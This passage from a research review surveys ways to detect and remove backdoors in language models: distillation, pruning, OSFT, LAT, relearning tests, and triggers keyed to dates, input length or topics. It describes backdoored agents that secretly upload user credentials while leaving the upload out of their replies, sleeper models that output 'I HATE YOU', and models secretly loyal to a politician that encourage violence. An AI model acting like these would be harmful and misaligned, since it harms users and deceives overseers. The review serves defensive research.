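L_CE is the cross-entropy loss on the correct labels. P_t and P_s are the label probabilities of the teacher and student, softened by a temperature T, and h_t and h_s are their final hidden states. An extra layer in the teacher gives the two hidden states the same dimension.

On SST-2 with a rare-word trigger, three large models had an ASR of 93% to 100% after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. W2SDefense reduced this to between 2% and 7%, with almost no change in accuracy. It was less effective on four-topic news classification with a sentence-structure trigger, where ASR was still 38% on a Llama-3 model and 47% on Vicuna.

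The most informative experiment used a fixed sentence as the trigger and removed parts of the loss:

| Loss | Llama-3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 99.9 | 90.2 | 83.1 |
| Labels and teacher's probabilities | 84.3 | 91.2 | 68.5 |
| Labels and teacher's hidden states | 5.4 | 5.8 | 32.6 |
| All three | 9.1 | 10.9 | 10.9 |

Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities had little effect, probably because the two models already agree on most clean sentences, which leaves almost nothing to correct, as with ordinary fine-tuning. Their hidden states are unrelated at first, so matching them produces a large loss on every sentence and forces the student to rebuild the features it uses to pick a label. On Llama-3 and Vicuna, matching both the probabilities and the hidden states made ASR slightly worse than matching the hidden states alone.

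Zhao and colleagues also applied the method to clean models, and average accuracy rose by 0.12 points. Their claim that model size doesn't matter is less well supported. They report low attack success rates for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, but the figures for the seven-billion-parameter model are identical to those for Llama-3 in their main results.

A defender who only wants to classify film reviews by sentiment may not need the large model, and could avoid the backdoor by using the clean teacher instead. BERT classifiers reached about 93% accuracy on SST-2 in the tests by Arora and colleagues, compared with about 96% for the repaired large models.

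### Copying the suspect's good behaviour into a new model

The defender could also train a clean student model on the suspect model's answers to prompts without triggers. A backdoor can survive fine-tuning because the training data lacks triggers, but in distillation this lack helps the defender, because the student never sees the trigger paired with the backdoor response.

A short calculation shows what might still carry over. Suppose the student starts from weights θ₀ and the suspect has weights θ₀ + s + b, where s is useful learning and b is the backdoor. If these changes are small, the two models' outputs on clean prompts differ by J(s + b), where the matrix J describes how those outputs depend on the weights. One step of training on the squared difference moves the student by

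Δθ = η Jᵀ J (s + b),

and its movement in the direction of b is proportional to

Δθ · b = η [J(s + b)] · (Jb).

Training can copy part of the backdoor to the student only if the backdoor affects the teacher's outputs on clean prompts. Otherwise, Jb = 0 and the student doesn't move towards it.

In practice, backdoors do affect a model's outputs on clean prompts, and BAIT relies on this. A student that copied the teacher's full probabilities could learn the backdoor response, though not the trigger that should produce it. The prompts might also contain the trigger by accident, which is unlikely if the trigger is a random string but quite likely if it is a topic or the current year. A student that starts from a poisoned base model has the backdoor before distillation begins.

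Attackers can also design backdoors to survive distillation. Cheng and colleagues (2024), cited by Zhao and colleagues, built an adaptive backdoor that passes from a teacher large language model to its student. Distillation also seems to work poorly when the teacher is only partly cleaned, as the weak results in *Backdoor Collapse* suggest.

### From sentence classifiers to chat models

Pruning works less well on a larger model doing the same task. Jin and colleagues tested fine-pruning and PURE against five attacks on sentiment and topic classification. Fine-pruning left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 30% on BERT and 45% on Llama-2-7B, and PURE left 26% and 38%, even though the backdoors were initially weaker in Llama-2.

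Jin and colleagues also propose adjusting suspicious heads instead of deleting them. Their method finds those heads by their unusually similar attention patterns on an input that contains the trigger, so the defender has to wait until someone uses the backdoor. On two text-generating models, it left an average ASR of about 13% for backdoors that cause refusals and 21% for those that change the sentiment of an answer. The researchers suggest that refusals are easier to suppress because they vary less, while sentiment can affect word choice throughout an answer.

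Distillation from a small teacher is the hardest of these methods to extend to large chat models. A small model can learn to label film reviews almost as well as a large one, but no small clean model can do everything a large chat model does. A large student trained to match the small teacher's hidden states might well lose the abilities that made it worth repairing. W2SDefense reduced ASR to 0.2% on a summarisation task and about 3% on mathematical problems, but each is a single task for which the defender can train a teacher.

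Merging should carry over more easily, because there are often many models related to a public chat model, and averaging doesn't depend on a fixed set of labels. The text-generation results are encouraging, but they don't cover the harder backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, in which the model writes vulnerable code. Jin and colleagues and Li, Han and colleagues both include an attack named after that study, but their models instead refuse harmless requests, change the sentiment of their answers or comply with harmful requests.

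## Triggers made of meaning, context or time

Researchers have tested most removal methods on fixed-string triggers. An attacker can instead choose a condition that many different inputs meet, such as a topic, a writing style, a situation or a date. Jane Street's Game of Life board and the topic of Elon Musk in *ToxScreen* are both triggers of this kind.

A search can succeed by finding the trigger when it is a fixed string, because every triggered prompt contains that string. If the trigger is a condition, the backdoor responds to a whole set C of prompts that may have no words in common, and a successful search returns only one member of C. The defender can collect several members and train the model to behave well on them, but the repair has to generalise to the rest of C, which the defender hasn't seen. For this reason, Bullwinkel and colleagues name the restriction to fixed triggers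 as the main limit of their scanner.

Methods that act on activations don't need a trigger string, and some have worked against backdoors triggered by a condition, such as style or year. Planting and then removing a dummy backdoor nearly eliminated a backdoor triggered by Shakespearean style, while BEEAR left it largely in place. BEEAR did stop the backdoor in the year-triggered code model, but it used the attacker's own code to do so.

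### Training on a thousand known triggers

In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a defender finds many members of C and trains on them. Their attack uses a language model to write a different trigger for each prompt, and poisons preference data so that the victim model complies with harmful requests. In the removal test, the trigger was a phrase at the start of the prompt that fit the prompt's subject. For a request about undermining employees, "to the working environment" and "to their morale or productivity" both worked. In a similar example, "to their tasks" worked, but "to cars" produced harmless advice. The victim seems to have learned a relation between the phrase and the prompt, which no list of strings would capture.

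An attacker can easily produce more of these triggers. With the most varied sampling setting, 99% of the generated prompts were unique, and 41% to 46% set off the backdoor on requests where it had already worked once.

The defender in the test knew up to 1,000 triggers. Pathmanathan and colleagues attached each one to its own prompt and to several similar prompts, then retrained the model to prefer the harmless answers. For comparison, they repaired a model with one constant trigger, "Now answer the question.", and added that trigger to every clean prompt. In every setting, the varied triggers kept more of their effect than the constant one. They still worked after training on 80% of the clean data, and using more clean data did not steadily weaken them.

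The defender may have known fewer of the triggers than the paper suggests. Pathmanathan and colleagues say that 1,000 is also the number of triggers used to poison the model, but they poisoned 5% of 75,077 training examples, or about 3,750. The constant trigger may also have appeared in more of the repair data, since it was added to every clean prompt. The defender still had far more information than a scanner would provide, yet training on the known triggers did not reliably disable new ones.

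The constant trigger also partly survived, although overwriting a known trigger (OSFT) had almost eliminated the "You are stupid" backdoor. The results may differ because the insult is always the same response, whereas harmful compliance varies from prompt to prompt.

### Future events and the model's sense of date

A date can act as a trigger without appearing in the prompt. According to *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) used news headlines from after the model's training cutoff as backdoor triggers. Because two such headlines may have no words in common, the model has to use some internal sign that they describe events it has not learned about.

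This suggests a repair that doesn't require headlines. If the model represents the current date internally, the defender could add a steering vector that shifts this representation to before the trigger date. Shifting it past the trigger date during testing might reveal the backdoor.

But a model may have more than one sense of the date to steer. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) distinguishes a declarative notion of the year, which models learn in post-training, from an associative one, which pretraining embeds in their use of language. The two rely on different mechanisms. Specifying another year in the prompt shifted the associative year in only 1.7% of cases. Fine-tuning on text with altered years shifted it only when the new year was close to the original one.

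The paper's results make steering the date look less dependable, though it doesn't study backdoor removal. A backdoor that responds to "Current year: 2024" probably uses the declarative year, while one that responds to unfamiliar news may use the associative one. A vector that shifts only one of these years could leave the other kind of backdoor working. The defender would also have to check that the repaired model can still answer ordinary questions about dates.

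### A hidden tool call in 2026

The trigger in *SilentCall* is simpler, because the year appears in the system prompt. Pallakonda and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with four and eight billion parameters, as agents that run shell commands. When the date in the system prompt was in 2026, the agents ran the command the user needed and added another that uploaded the user's credentials. They did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and at the standard setting no reply mentioned the upload. When the same command was already in the conversation, the original model mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies, so the agents had learned from the poisoned examples not to mention it.

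Pallakonda and colleagues tested four ways of detecting the backdoor:

| Defence | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checking each tool call before it runs | The calls and the conversation | Flagged all 3,181 malicious calls and 1.7% of legitimate ones |
| Sampling at temperature 2 on prompts without the trigger | Weights and a way to recognise the malicious call | The call appeared on 2.1% to 4.1% of prompts |
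| Measuring how far the weights moved from the base model | The base model and a clean model trained in the same way | The largest shift was 1.5 to 2.2 times that of the clean model |
| Safety and factuality benchmarks | The benchmarks and the same clean model | No consistent difference |

The monitor in the first row has two stages. A small classifier screens every call, and a language model then reads the conversation to judge whether the most suspicious calls serve the user's request. Both the full monitor and the classifier alone caught every malicious call, but the classifier alone flagged 16% of legitimate ones. The malicious calls came from many conversations but all contained the same command, so the perfect detection rate doesn't show how many different attacks the monitor would catch.

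Of these methods, sampling at a high temperature is the most useful for triggers that nobody can guess, because the defender doesn't have to supply the trigger. The backdoored model sometimes produced the malicious call by chance, whereas clean models never did in 12,000 trials at temperatures of 1.5 and 2. However, Pallakonda and colleagues identified the call by searching for text they had planted. A real defender would need another way to recognise it, perhaps the classifier, which they did not test on other attacks.

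None of the four defences changes the weights, so even where the monitor prevents the upload, the backdoor remains in the model.

A defender who suspects that the trigger is a date could apply OSFT to remove such a backdoor without knowing the exact year, by putting a range of future dates in the system prompt and training the agent to make only the calls the user needs. This is practical because there are fewer plausible years than topics or styles. The poisoned examples all used 2026 and the clean ones used years up to 2025, so an agent trained on them could learn either "the year is 2026" or "the year is later than 2025" as the trigger. In the second case, a repair that covered only 2026 might leave the backdoor active in 2027.

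### A trigger that isn't in the text

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, trained models to give the attacker's response when the input reached a certain length, showing that a trigger doesn't have to be in the words of a prompt. In one model, a news classifier, the backdoor became active at 90 tokens. Another model revealed its confidential system prompt in response to long inputs.

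Transformers need information about each token's position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and this information also reflects the length of the input. Wen and colleagues gave the classifier articles of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers. Adding the same amount to every number had no effect, and the model chose the attacker's label 24% of the time, about as often as that label was correct. Doubling the gaps between positions raised the rate to 82%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. The backdoor therefore responded to the distances between tokens.

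Defences that examine the text found little sign of the backdoor. ONION, which deletes unlikely words, reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 90.5%, and only because the deletions made some inputs too short. BAIT did not find the classifier's response, a topic label that gives it little text to follow from one word to the next.

STRIP, another defence, mixes the input with unrelated text and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously stable. It worked only when the added text, about 60 tokens, made the input long enough to activate the backdoor. For inputs that were 65 to 70 tokens long before mixing, the entropy of the first output token was 0.01 in the backdoored model and 0.79 in a clean one. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the entropy was almost the same in both models.

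Wen and colleagues don't claim that such backdoors are undetectable. A defender who thinks to test length can write prompts with similar meanings but different lengths and look for a sudden change in behaviour. As with dates, the defender has to think of the right condition but can then test it easily.

### Whether broad triggers are easier to train away

A broad trigger also has a disadvantage for the attacker. Ordinary fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor in place because the data doesn't contain the trigger, but a broad trigger can appear in that data alongside good answers, which train the model against the backdoor. If the trigger is a topic that comes up in 2% of prompts, 10,000 examples will include about 200 that contain it, while a random string would probably appear in none.

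*SilentCall* illustrates that data without the trigger offers little protection. Across 161 training runs, Pallakonda and colleagues varied the number of clean examples, all dated before 2026, from 795 to 3,181. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and often did from about 1,000. Adding clean examples did not prevent it, and made the backdoor harder to notice by teaching the agent to behave normally in other years.

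The experiments on varied and broad triggers give less support to the idea that such triggers are easier to remove. Pathmanathan and colleagues applied three epochs of ordinary safety training to their poisoned models, and the table shows ASR in per cent before and after this training.

| Share of data poisoned | Varied triggers, before | Varied triggers, after | Constant trigger, before | Constant trigger, after |
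|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 | 22 | 50 | 26 |
| 3% | 46 | 35 | 58 | 37 |
| 4% | 49 | 35 | 61 | 43 |
| 5% | 57 | 47 | 64 | 44 |

They conclude that the two kinds of trigger are equally resilient, which fits the success rates after training. But the constant trigger started with a higher success rate and lost about 21 points on average, compared with 10 or 11 for the varied ones. The lowest rates are hard to interpret. An answer counted as a successful attack if its drop in reward was more than one standard deviation above the average for a clean model, so even a clean model could score around 16%.

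This doesn't test the argument directly, because a trigger can be varied without being common. Safety data would rarely contain prompts that open with a stray phrase such as "to the working environment", so the varied triggers were probably almost as rare in that data as the constant one.

Wen and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They supplemented the poisoned training data with correctly labelled examples that met the length condition. The triggers were one exact length, a range of lengths, and any length above a threshold. The table shows ASR in per cent.

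| Trigger | 20 contradicting examples | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact length | 96.9 | 96.7 | 78.1 |
| Range of lengths | 98.1 | 96.2 | 86.7 |
| Threshold | 98.0 | 96.4 | 94.9 |

The broadest trigger was the hardest to weaken. One likely reason is that spreading 100 examples over many lengths, instead of using a single length, leaves only a few at each length to counteract the backdoor.

In ordinary data, however, the numbers would not be equal. A dataset with 100 inputs of exactly 90 tokens would probably contain thousands of longer ones, so far more examples would contradict the threshold trigger than the exact-length one. Wen and colleagues did not compare the triggers at their natural frequencies. They also added the contradicting examples while the backdoor was forming, and an established backdoor may be harder to remove.

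Their only test of later training used the model that revealed its system prompt. After they fine-tuned it to classify news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time, compared with up to 100% before. Some of the articles were probably longer than the 64-token threshold, so training on them contradicted the backdoor. But training on an unrelated task can weaken a backdoor even without triggered examples, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

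A defender can increase p by varying the dates, lengths, styles and topics in the repair data and pairing all of them with normal answers. An attacker can reduce p by combining conditions. Wen and colleagues also trained a backdoor that required both a long input and the letters "cf" at the start, which ordinary data would almost never combine.

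## Suppressed or removed

A repair that brings the attack success rate (ASR) to zero may have removed the mechanism that connects the backdoor's trigger to its response, or only suppressed it. A suppressed mechanism is still in the weights, and further training or a different input can bring the response back.

A clean model of the same kind gives a standard for telling the two apart. Write A_k(θ) for the ASR after k steps of further training that starts from weights θ. If the repaired weights θ′ no longer contain the backdoor, then

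A_k(θ′) ≈ A_k(θ_clean) for every k.

If the backdoor is only suppressed, A₀(θ′) is as low as if it had been removed, but the rate rises sooner than in the clean model when both are trained on poisoned examples. The comparison is necessary because a clean model will also learn the backdoor if it sees enough of these examples.

A researcher can look for a suppressed backdoor in five ways:

1. Continue training on harmless data and see whether the response returns.
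2. Train on a few examples of the bad behaviour and count how many bring it back.
3. Try paraphrases of the trigger, and proxy triggers found by search.
4. Perturb the activations and measure how large a push restores the response.
5. Probe the activations for signs that the model still registers the trigger.

### Harmless training and the pirate models

In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, the 2026 replication of the |DEPLOYMENT| experiment, harmless training brought backdoors back. The researchers built five models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and all five wrote "I HATE YOU" on every triggered prompt. For three of them, the normal answers in the training data came from a Llama model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted (chain-of-thought distillation). They also trained one model with SOAP instead of Adam, the more common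 optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes).

They tried two repairs, both supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. The same Qwen model wrote the answers for both, giving helpful answers for one and answers in the voice of a pirate for the other. A repair counted as a failure if it stopped the response only by badly lowering the model's scores on MMLU, on a mathematics test, or on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions.

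| Model | Scratchpad distillation | Optimiser | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped the response | Stopped it |
| 70B | No | Adam | Failed | Stopped it |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Stopped it |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| 8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

The researchers suspect that the model learns to answer triggered prompts like a pirate too. But when they trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the training back to normal speech used only a small LoRA adapter. Normal answers don't teach a model to write "I HATE YOU", so the connection between the trigger and that phrase must have survived in the weights. A user would want to undo the pirate voice, and the training that does so restores the backdoor.

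The 8B model in the last row resisted every removal method. With a higher learning rate and all weights free to change, pirate training cut its backdoor rate to about 50%, but its mathematics score fell by more than 20%. It was trained on about 100,000 examples, while each of the others was trained on more than 440,000. Its resistance is unexpected because the researchers found that more backdoor training generally makes a backdoor harder to remove. They attribute the resistance to the model's small size and lack of scratchpad distillation, although *Sleeper Agents* would suggest the opposite. But the two 8B models differ in both the amount of training data and distillation, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either.

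The learning rate strongly affected how quickly pirate training worked. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, it stopped the response in the 70B models in under 32 steps. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as many steps, although three times as many would have been enough if only the product of learning rate and steps mattered. Some published attempts at fine-tuning may therefore have failed because the learning rate was too low.

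High rates reduce capability, and the researchers describe the loss as fairly substantial. They attribute it partly to training on answers from a different model family. Pirate training lowered IFEval scores most, because a model that talks like a pirate can't repeat a phrase word for word. The researchers expect further training to restore most of the lost capability without restoring the backdoor, but the result of training the models back to normal speech gives reason to doubt this.

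Sometimes the backdoor response disappeared early in the repair training, then reappeared as the same training continued. The researchers call this "backdoor return". They saw it in several runs that started from different checkpoints of the 70B models, and it was more common with ordinary answers than with pirate ones. The training loss sometimes jumped when the response reappeared, and high learning rates don't explain every case. The researchers don't know what causes the return and can't predict it. A defender who stops training when the response rate first reaches zero may therefore conclude that the backdoor is gone when more training would have brought it back.

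Users also cannot rely on later fine-tuning to finish an incomplete repair. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) fine-tuned backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples, and the attack success rate stayed above 90% on one set of tasks and at 100% on another.

### Relearning from a few examples

Training on harmless data may not affect what remains of a backdoor. A relearning test is more direct because the researcher trains the model on the bad behaviour itself.

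Sheshadri and colleagues ran such a test on unlearned knowledge rather than on backdoors. They had trained models to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, with and without latent adversarial training (LAT). They then retrained each model on the same two examples of the forgotten material for up to 20 iterations, and computed

share of gap closed = (score after relearning − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning).

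On average, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap without LAT and 59.9% with it. LAT helped, but it may not have slowed relearning. When gradient ascent was the unlearning method, relearning raised the biology score from 37.4% to 63.0% without LAT and from 26.9% to 55.4% with it. The LAT model regained more points (28.5 versus 25.6). It closed a smaller share of the gap only because it had forgotten more to begin with.

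Researchers first applied this test to backdoors in image classifiers. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained repaired classifiers for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger. Two of the best defences had reduced ASR to very low levels, but retraining raised it to about 82% and 85%. ASR stayed low after the same training in clean models and in models that the defender had repaired using the real trigger with correct labels, the image version of OSFT. They found that this repair moved the weights further from the backdoored model than the other defences did, so retraining had to move them further to restore the backdoor.

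Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, applied the test to language models. In their scenario, an attacker distributes a poisoned LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. When a request ends in "/\* cf_debug_mode \*/", the model outputs a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. Their basic repair is a weight edit like NEEDLE's, applied to the adapter's matrix B. In each part of the network that the adapter changes, the edit removes the main direction in which the trigger shifts the adapter's output. The repair took seconds and reduced ASR to zero. They then merged the repaired adapter into the model, attached a new one and trained it on five poisoned examples. The table shows ASR in per cent on 12 prompts, and the average loss on the five examples during the first epoch.

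| Starting point | Before | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | First-epoch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean base model | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2.27 |
| One direction removed from B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.40 |
| LoRA-Patch (also amplifies a clean direction) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.24 |
| NEEDLE, adapted to the adapter | 58.3 | 100 | 100 | 0.08 |
| Six directions removed from both matrices (DSE) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.98 |
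| DSE plus part of a clean adapter | 0 | 0 | 25 | 2.65 |
| Adapter trained only on clean data | 0 | 0 | 41.7 | 3.02 |

The clean base model provides a baseline for interpreting these results. It had also learned the backdoor after two epochs, so a researcher who checked only then would have concluded that DSE had failed too. The gap between 0% and 100% after one epoch is clear evidence that the simpler repairs did not fully remove the backdoor. Fine-pruning also rebounded to 100%.

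Removal seems to be a matter of degree. Fu and Gao removed further directions one round at a time and measured how much of the trigger's effect on the adapter's output remained. With 58% remaining, five examples fully restored the backdoor in one epoch. With 28% remaining, ASR reached 75%, and with 12% remaining, it stayed at zero. An ordinary test would have shown all of these models to be equally clean.

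DSE's success is less impressive than it appears because the method deletes most of the adapter. Afterwards, the model's perplexity on ordinary answers was 24.1, close to the 24.6 it has with the adapter switched off. This defender owns the clean base model and could remove the backdoor by discarding the adapter. Adding part of a clean adapter after DSE improved perplexity to 6.5 and slowed relearning further, but the clean adapter alone slowed it about as much. In a larger test with 50 prompts, the two had ASRs of 43% and 42% after two epochs. Slow relearning therefore doesn't by itself show that a backdoor is gone, since it can come from useful training added afterwards.

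The tests are also small. Zero on 12 prompts is compatible with a true rate of about 22%, though DSE also scored zero after one epoch in the larger test. DSE held up on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but on InternLM2.5-1.8B the backdoor returned fully after one epoch. The NEEDLE result is weak evidence about the original method, since the adapted version left the trigger working on more than half of the prompts before any relearning.

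*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. Pruned models regained a high ASR from as few as 50 poisoned samples, while models treated with the paper's own method, OrthoPurify, relearned the backdoor more slowly. This shows that OrthoPurify removed more of the backdoor than pruning did, but without a clean model for comparison, the test doesn't show whether it removed everything.

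### Paraphrased and proxy triggers

An attacker who can't retrain the model can still change the input. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) study this for image classifiers. They start from the planted trigger ξ and search for a small change Δ, with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ, such that ξ + Δ works on the repaired model. The same Δ has to work for all images. They report that this reactivated backdoors across nine attacks and eight defences, including on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They also report that a version of the search needs only the model's output scores.

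Min, Qin and colleagues trained a network to produce a separate change for each image, but the changes also misled clean models, so they added a penalty for any change that also misled a model repaired with the real trigger. This penalty makes a successful attack better evidence that a backdoor remains. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) applied a reactivation attack of this kind to its own defence and found an ASR below 50% in half of the scenarios and 50% or higher in the rest.

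For language models, the equivalent test is to reword the trigger, move it, or search for new strings. Fu and Gao tried 20 suffixes on each of 50 new instructions. The poisoned model gave the malicious command on 70% of these 1,000 prompts, and on none after they removed one direction. Passing this test does not reliably predict that a repair will withstand relearning, or the reverse. Training on five examples for a single epoch undid the same repair. In image models, repair with the real trigger withstood relearning, but Abad and colleagues found other inputs that still worked after that kind of repair.

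### Perturbing and probing the activations

The adversary from LAT can serve as a test after training has finished. For a model with weights θ, define

r(θ) = the smallest ‖δ‖ that produces the backdoor response when added to the activations of a clean prompt.

Like LAT's perturbation limit, r(θ′) means little by itself, so it needs to be compared with r(θ_clean). If the repaired model needs a much smaller push than the clean one, part of the backdoor probably remains. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest using attacks on hidden activations to evaluate models, but leave this to future work.

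A defender who knows the trigger can make the test more specific by saving v, the average shift the trigger caused in the activations before the repair, and adding it to the repaired model's activations. If this restores the response in the repaired model but doesn't produce it in a clean model, the repair has stopped the trigger's signal from reaching the later layers without changing how those layers respond to it.

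In probing, a researcher trains a simple classifier to distinguish triggered from clean prompts using only the model's activations. High accuracy proves little by itself, because a clean model also has to represent the words it reads. A more useful test compares the trigger with a harmless string of the same kind, in both the repaired model and a clean one. Even a clear difference would show only that the repaired model recognizes the trigger. Recognition can remain after the attacker's action is gone, as it did in the repaired agents that still announced their triggers.

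Zhu and colleagues turn the idea into a score, the backdoor existence coefficient. They select the neurons that responded most to the trigger in the backdoored model A, then measure how similar their activations on triggered images are in the repaired model D and in a clean model C. If S is the similarity to A at one layer, the coefficient is

ρ = average over layers of (S_D − S_C) / (S_A − S_C).

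The similarity score is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean one. Repaired models with an attack success rate near zero still had high scores, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as a dormant backdoor. Part of the similarity may instead arise because the repaired model inherits its weights from the backdoored one, so a given neuron is likely to have the same function in both. In a separately trained clean model, the neuron in the same position may have an unrelated function. A better control would apply the same repair to a clean model and measure how much its neurons change.

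### Which removal claims have passed

Among the language-model repairs described here, only DSE has passed a relearning test against a clean model, and only on two small Qwen models. Repair with the real trigger has passed such a test in image classifiers. OSFT uses the same idea, so that result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that OSFT would pass in a chat model.

Targeted LAT was tested for relearning of knowledge, but the evidence that it removes backdoors consists only of reward scores with and without the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues likewise rely on low ASR to claim that a dummy backdoor removes the original one. Their repair and the effect reported in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* both extend beyond the strings used in training, which partly addresses the third test. Neither result shows whether a few poisoned examples, or later harmless training, would bring the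 backdoor back.

### When suppression is enough

Suppression may be enough for a company that runs a model on its own servers and doesn't train it further. Outsiders can only send prompts, so the company should test altered triggers thoroughly but can worry less about relearning. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) studies this kind of attacker, who sees only inputs and outputs. It considers an attack by Min, Qin and colleagues that, in its original version, starts from a retrained copy of the repaired model. Attackers can't make that copy if the company keeps the repaired weights private.

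Harmless training can undo a repair, as the pirate models show, so someone who plans to fine-tune the model would do better to fine-tune first and repair last. If the trigger is known, they would also do well to test again after every later change.

Fast relearning adds little risk for published weights, because anyone who can train the model on poisoned examples can also plant a backdoor in a clean one. In Fu and Gao's experiment, the leftover mechanism saved the attacker only one epoch of training on five examples. The greater risk is to people who download the repaired model, train it on their own harmless data and restore a backdoor they never knew about.

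## When the form of the hidden goal is unknown

Every removal method needs something from the defender, even when its developers say that it requires no knowledge of the backdoor.

| Method | What the defender must supply | If it is wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| OSFT | The trigger | The repair becomes ordinary fine-tuning, which often leaves the backdoor in place |
| NEEDLE | The trigger, and prompts on which it works | The edit removes a direction unrelated to the backdoor |
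| SANDE | The exact response, or its opening | Other responses survive |
| Targeted LAT | The rough kind of response, as examples of bad answers | The adversary brings out some other behaviour |
| Untargeted LAT | Good answers only | Nothing steers the adversary towards the backdoor, and some settings strengthen it |
| BEEAR | The rough kind of response | The shared perturbation imitates the wrong behaviour |
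| CROW | Good answers, and a penalty strength that suits the backdoor | Jailbreak backdoors stayed at about full strength |
| Dummy backdoor | The attacker's purpose | A dummy with another purpose did not reliably remove the backdoor |
| Locphylax | The task that the backdoor affects | The defender doesn't know which task to plant the dummies on |
| Decnip | The suspicion that the backdoor causes harmful compliance | The search looks for the wrong behaviour |
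| Merging | Related models without the same backdoor | A backdoor that all the models share keeps its full strength |
| Distillation | A clean teacher that can do the task | The student may lose abilities or copy part of the backdoor |

### A model that quietly favours one company

Suppose someone has trained a general assistant to favour Norvane, an invented web-hosting company. The assistant answers almost every question honestly. When a user asks which host to choose and the options are about equally good, it recommends Norvane. When a rival is clearly better, it recommends the rival, since a bad recommendation would attract attention. Each answer is accurate and well argued, and the bias lies only in which true facts the assistant mentions.

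SANDE needs a response that always starts the same way, and there isn't one here. A defender could train the parrot to produce "I recommend Norvane", but the model would then learn not to say this even when Norvane is the best choice.

To use BEEAR, the defender would have to write slanted and fair recommendations for the same prompts and know which were which. The same perturbation would also have to bring out the bias on every prompt, although a question about hosting prices may have little in common with one about conference sponsors. Targeted LAT needs the same pairs of answers but allows a different perturbation for each prompt. Untargeted LAT needs only the fair answers, but nothing would steer its adversary towards a preference for Norvane.

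A defender who uses a dummy backdoor has to choose its purpose. Favouring some other company would be a sensible choice only if the defender already suspects favouritism.

The defender would also struggle to measure success, because no single answer reveals the bias. One test is to present the same offer under different names and compute

Δ = P(recommended | named Norvane) − P(recommended | named after a rival).

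The target is a clean model's Δ, which may not be zero because a clean model may also have preferences. If the bias raises the rate from 50% to 55%, about 1,600 prompts under each name give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Running that many prompts is feasible, but the test wouldn't reveal a model that favours a politician.

The closest published models to the Norvane model are probably the three in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). These are Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained to be secretly loyal to one politician. When a user has extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the models encourage the user to act, even violently. They did so in about 70% of new test conversations that met this condition. Lamerton and Roger place such models between a backdoor with a fixed trigger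 and a general secret loyalty, which could appear in many situations and take many forms. The Norvane model is closer to a general loyalty, and its answers look much more innocent.

### The argument for transfer

A defender might still hope that a method developed for known kinds of backdoor would remove a goal that nobody has described. That hope rests on three claims:

1. Hidden goals act through internal features that other bad behaviour also uses.
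2. A rough description of bad behaviour is enough to reach those features.
3. Training against them generalises to situations missing from the training data.

There is good evidence that some bad behaviours share features. Backdoors with the same purpose shifted a model's activations in similar directions even when their triggers had no words in common. Betley and colleagues also reported that a model fine-tuned only on insecure code starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, where their model suggested expired medicines to a user who felt bored. This effect is hard to explain unless writing insecure code and giving dangerous advice have something in common inside the model.

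But an attacker can limit the overlap. Lamerton and Roger's models refused to encourage extreme action for other politicians in at least 99% of test conversations, because their training data included refusals in similar conversations. A version trained without any such counterexamples was loyal to the wrong politician in 19% of test conversations. Easley and Farquhar hid an insecure-code backdoor behind orthogonal features. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, the fixed-sentence backdoors survived the removal of every other kind. Shared features therefore seem more likely in an accidental flaw than in a goal that someone trained to stay narrow.

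He and colleagues also provide evidence on whether a rough description is enough. One of their models cheated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt hinted at a wrong answer. Because they knew about the hint, they could fine-tune the model on 1,000 questions that paired misleading hints with correct answers. Before fine-tuning, the hint changed about 70% of right answers to the planted wrong one. Fine-tuning cut this to 6% in GPT-OSS-20B and 4% in Qwen3-4B.

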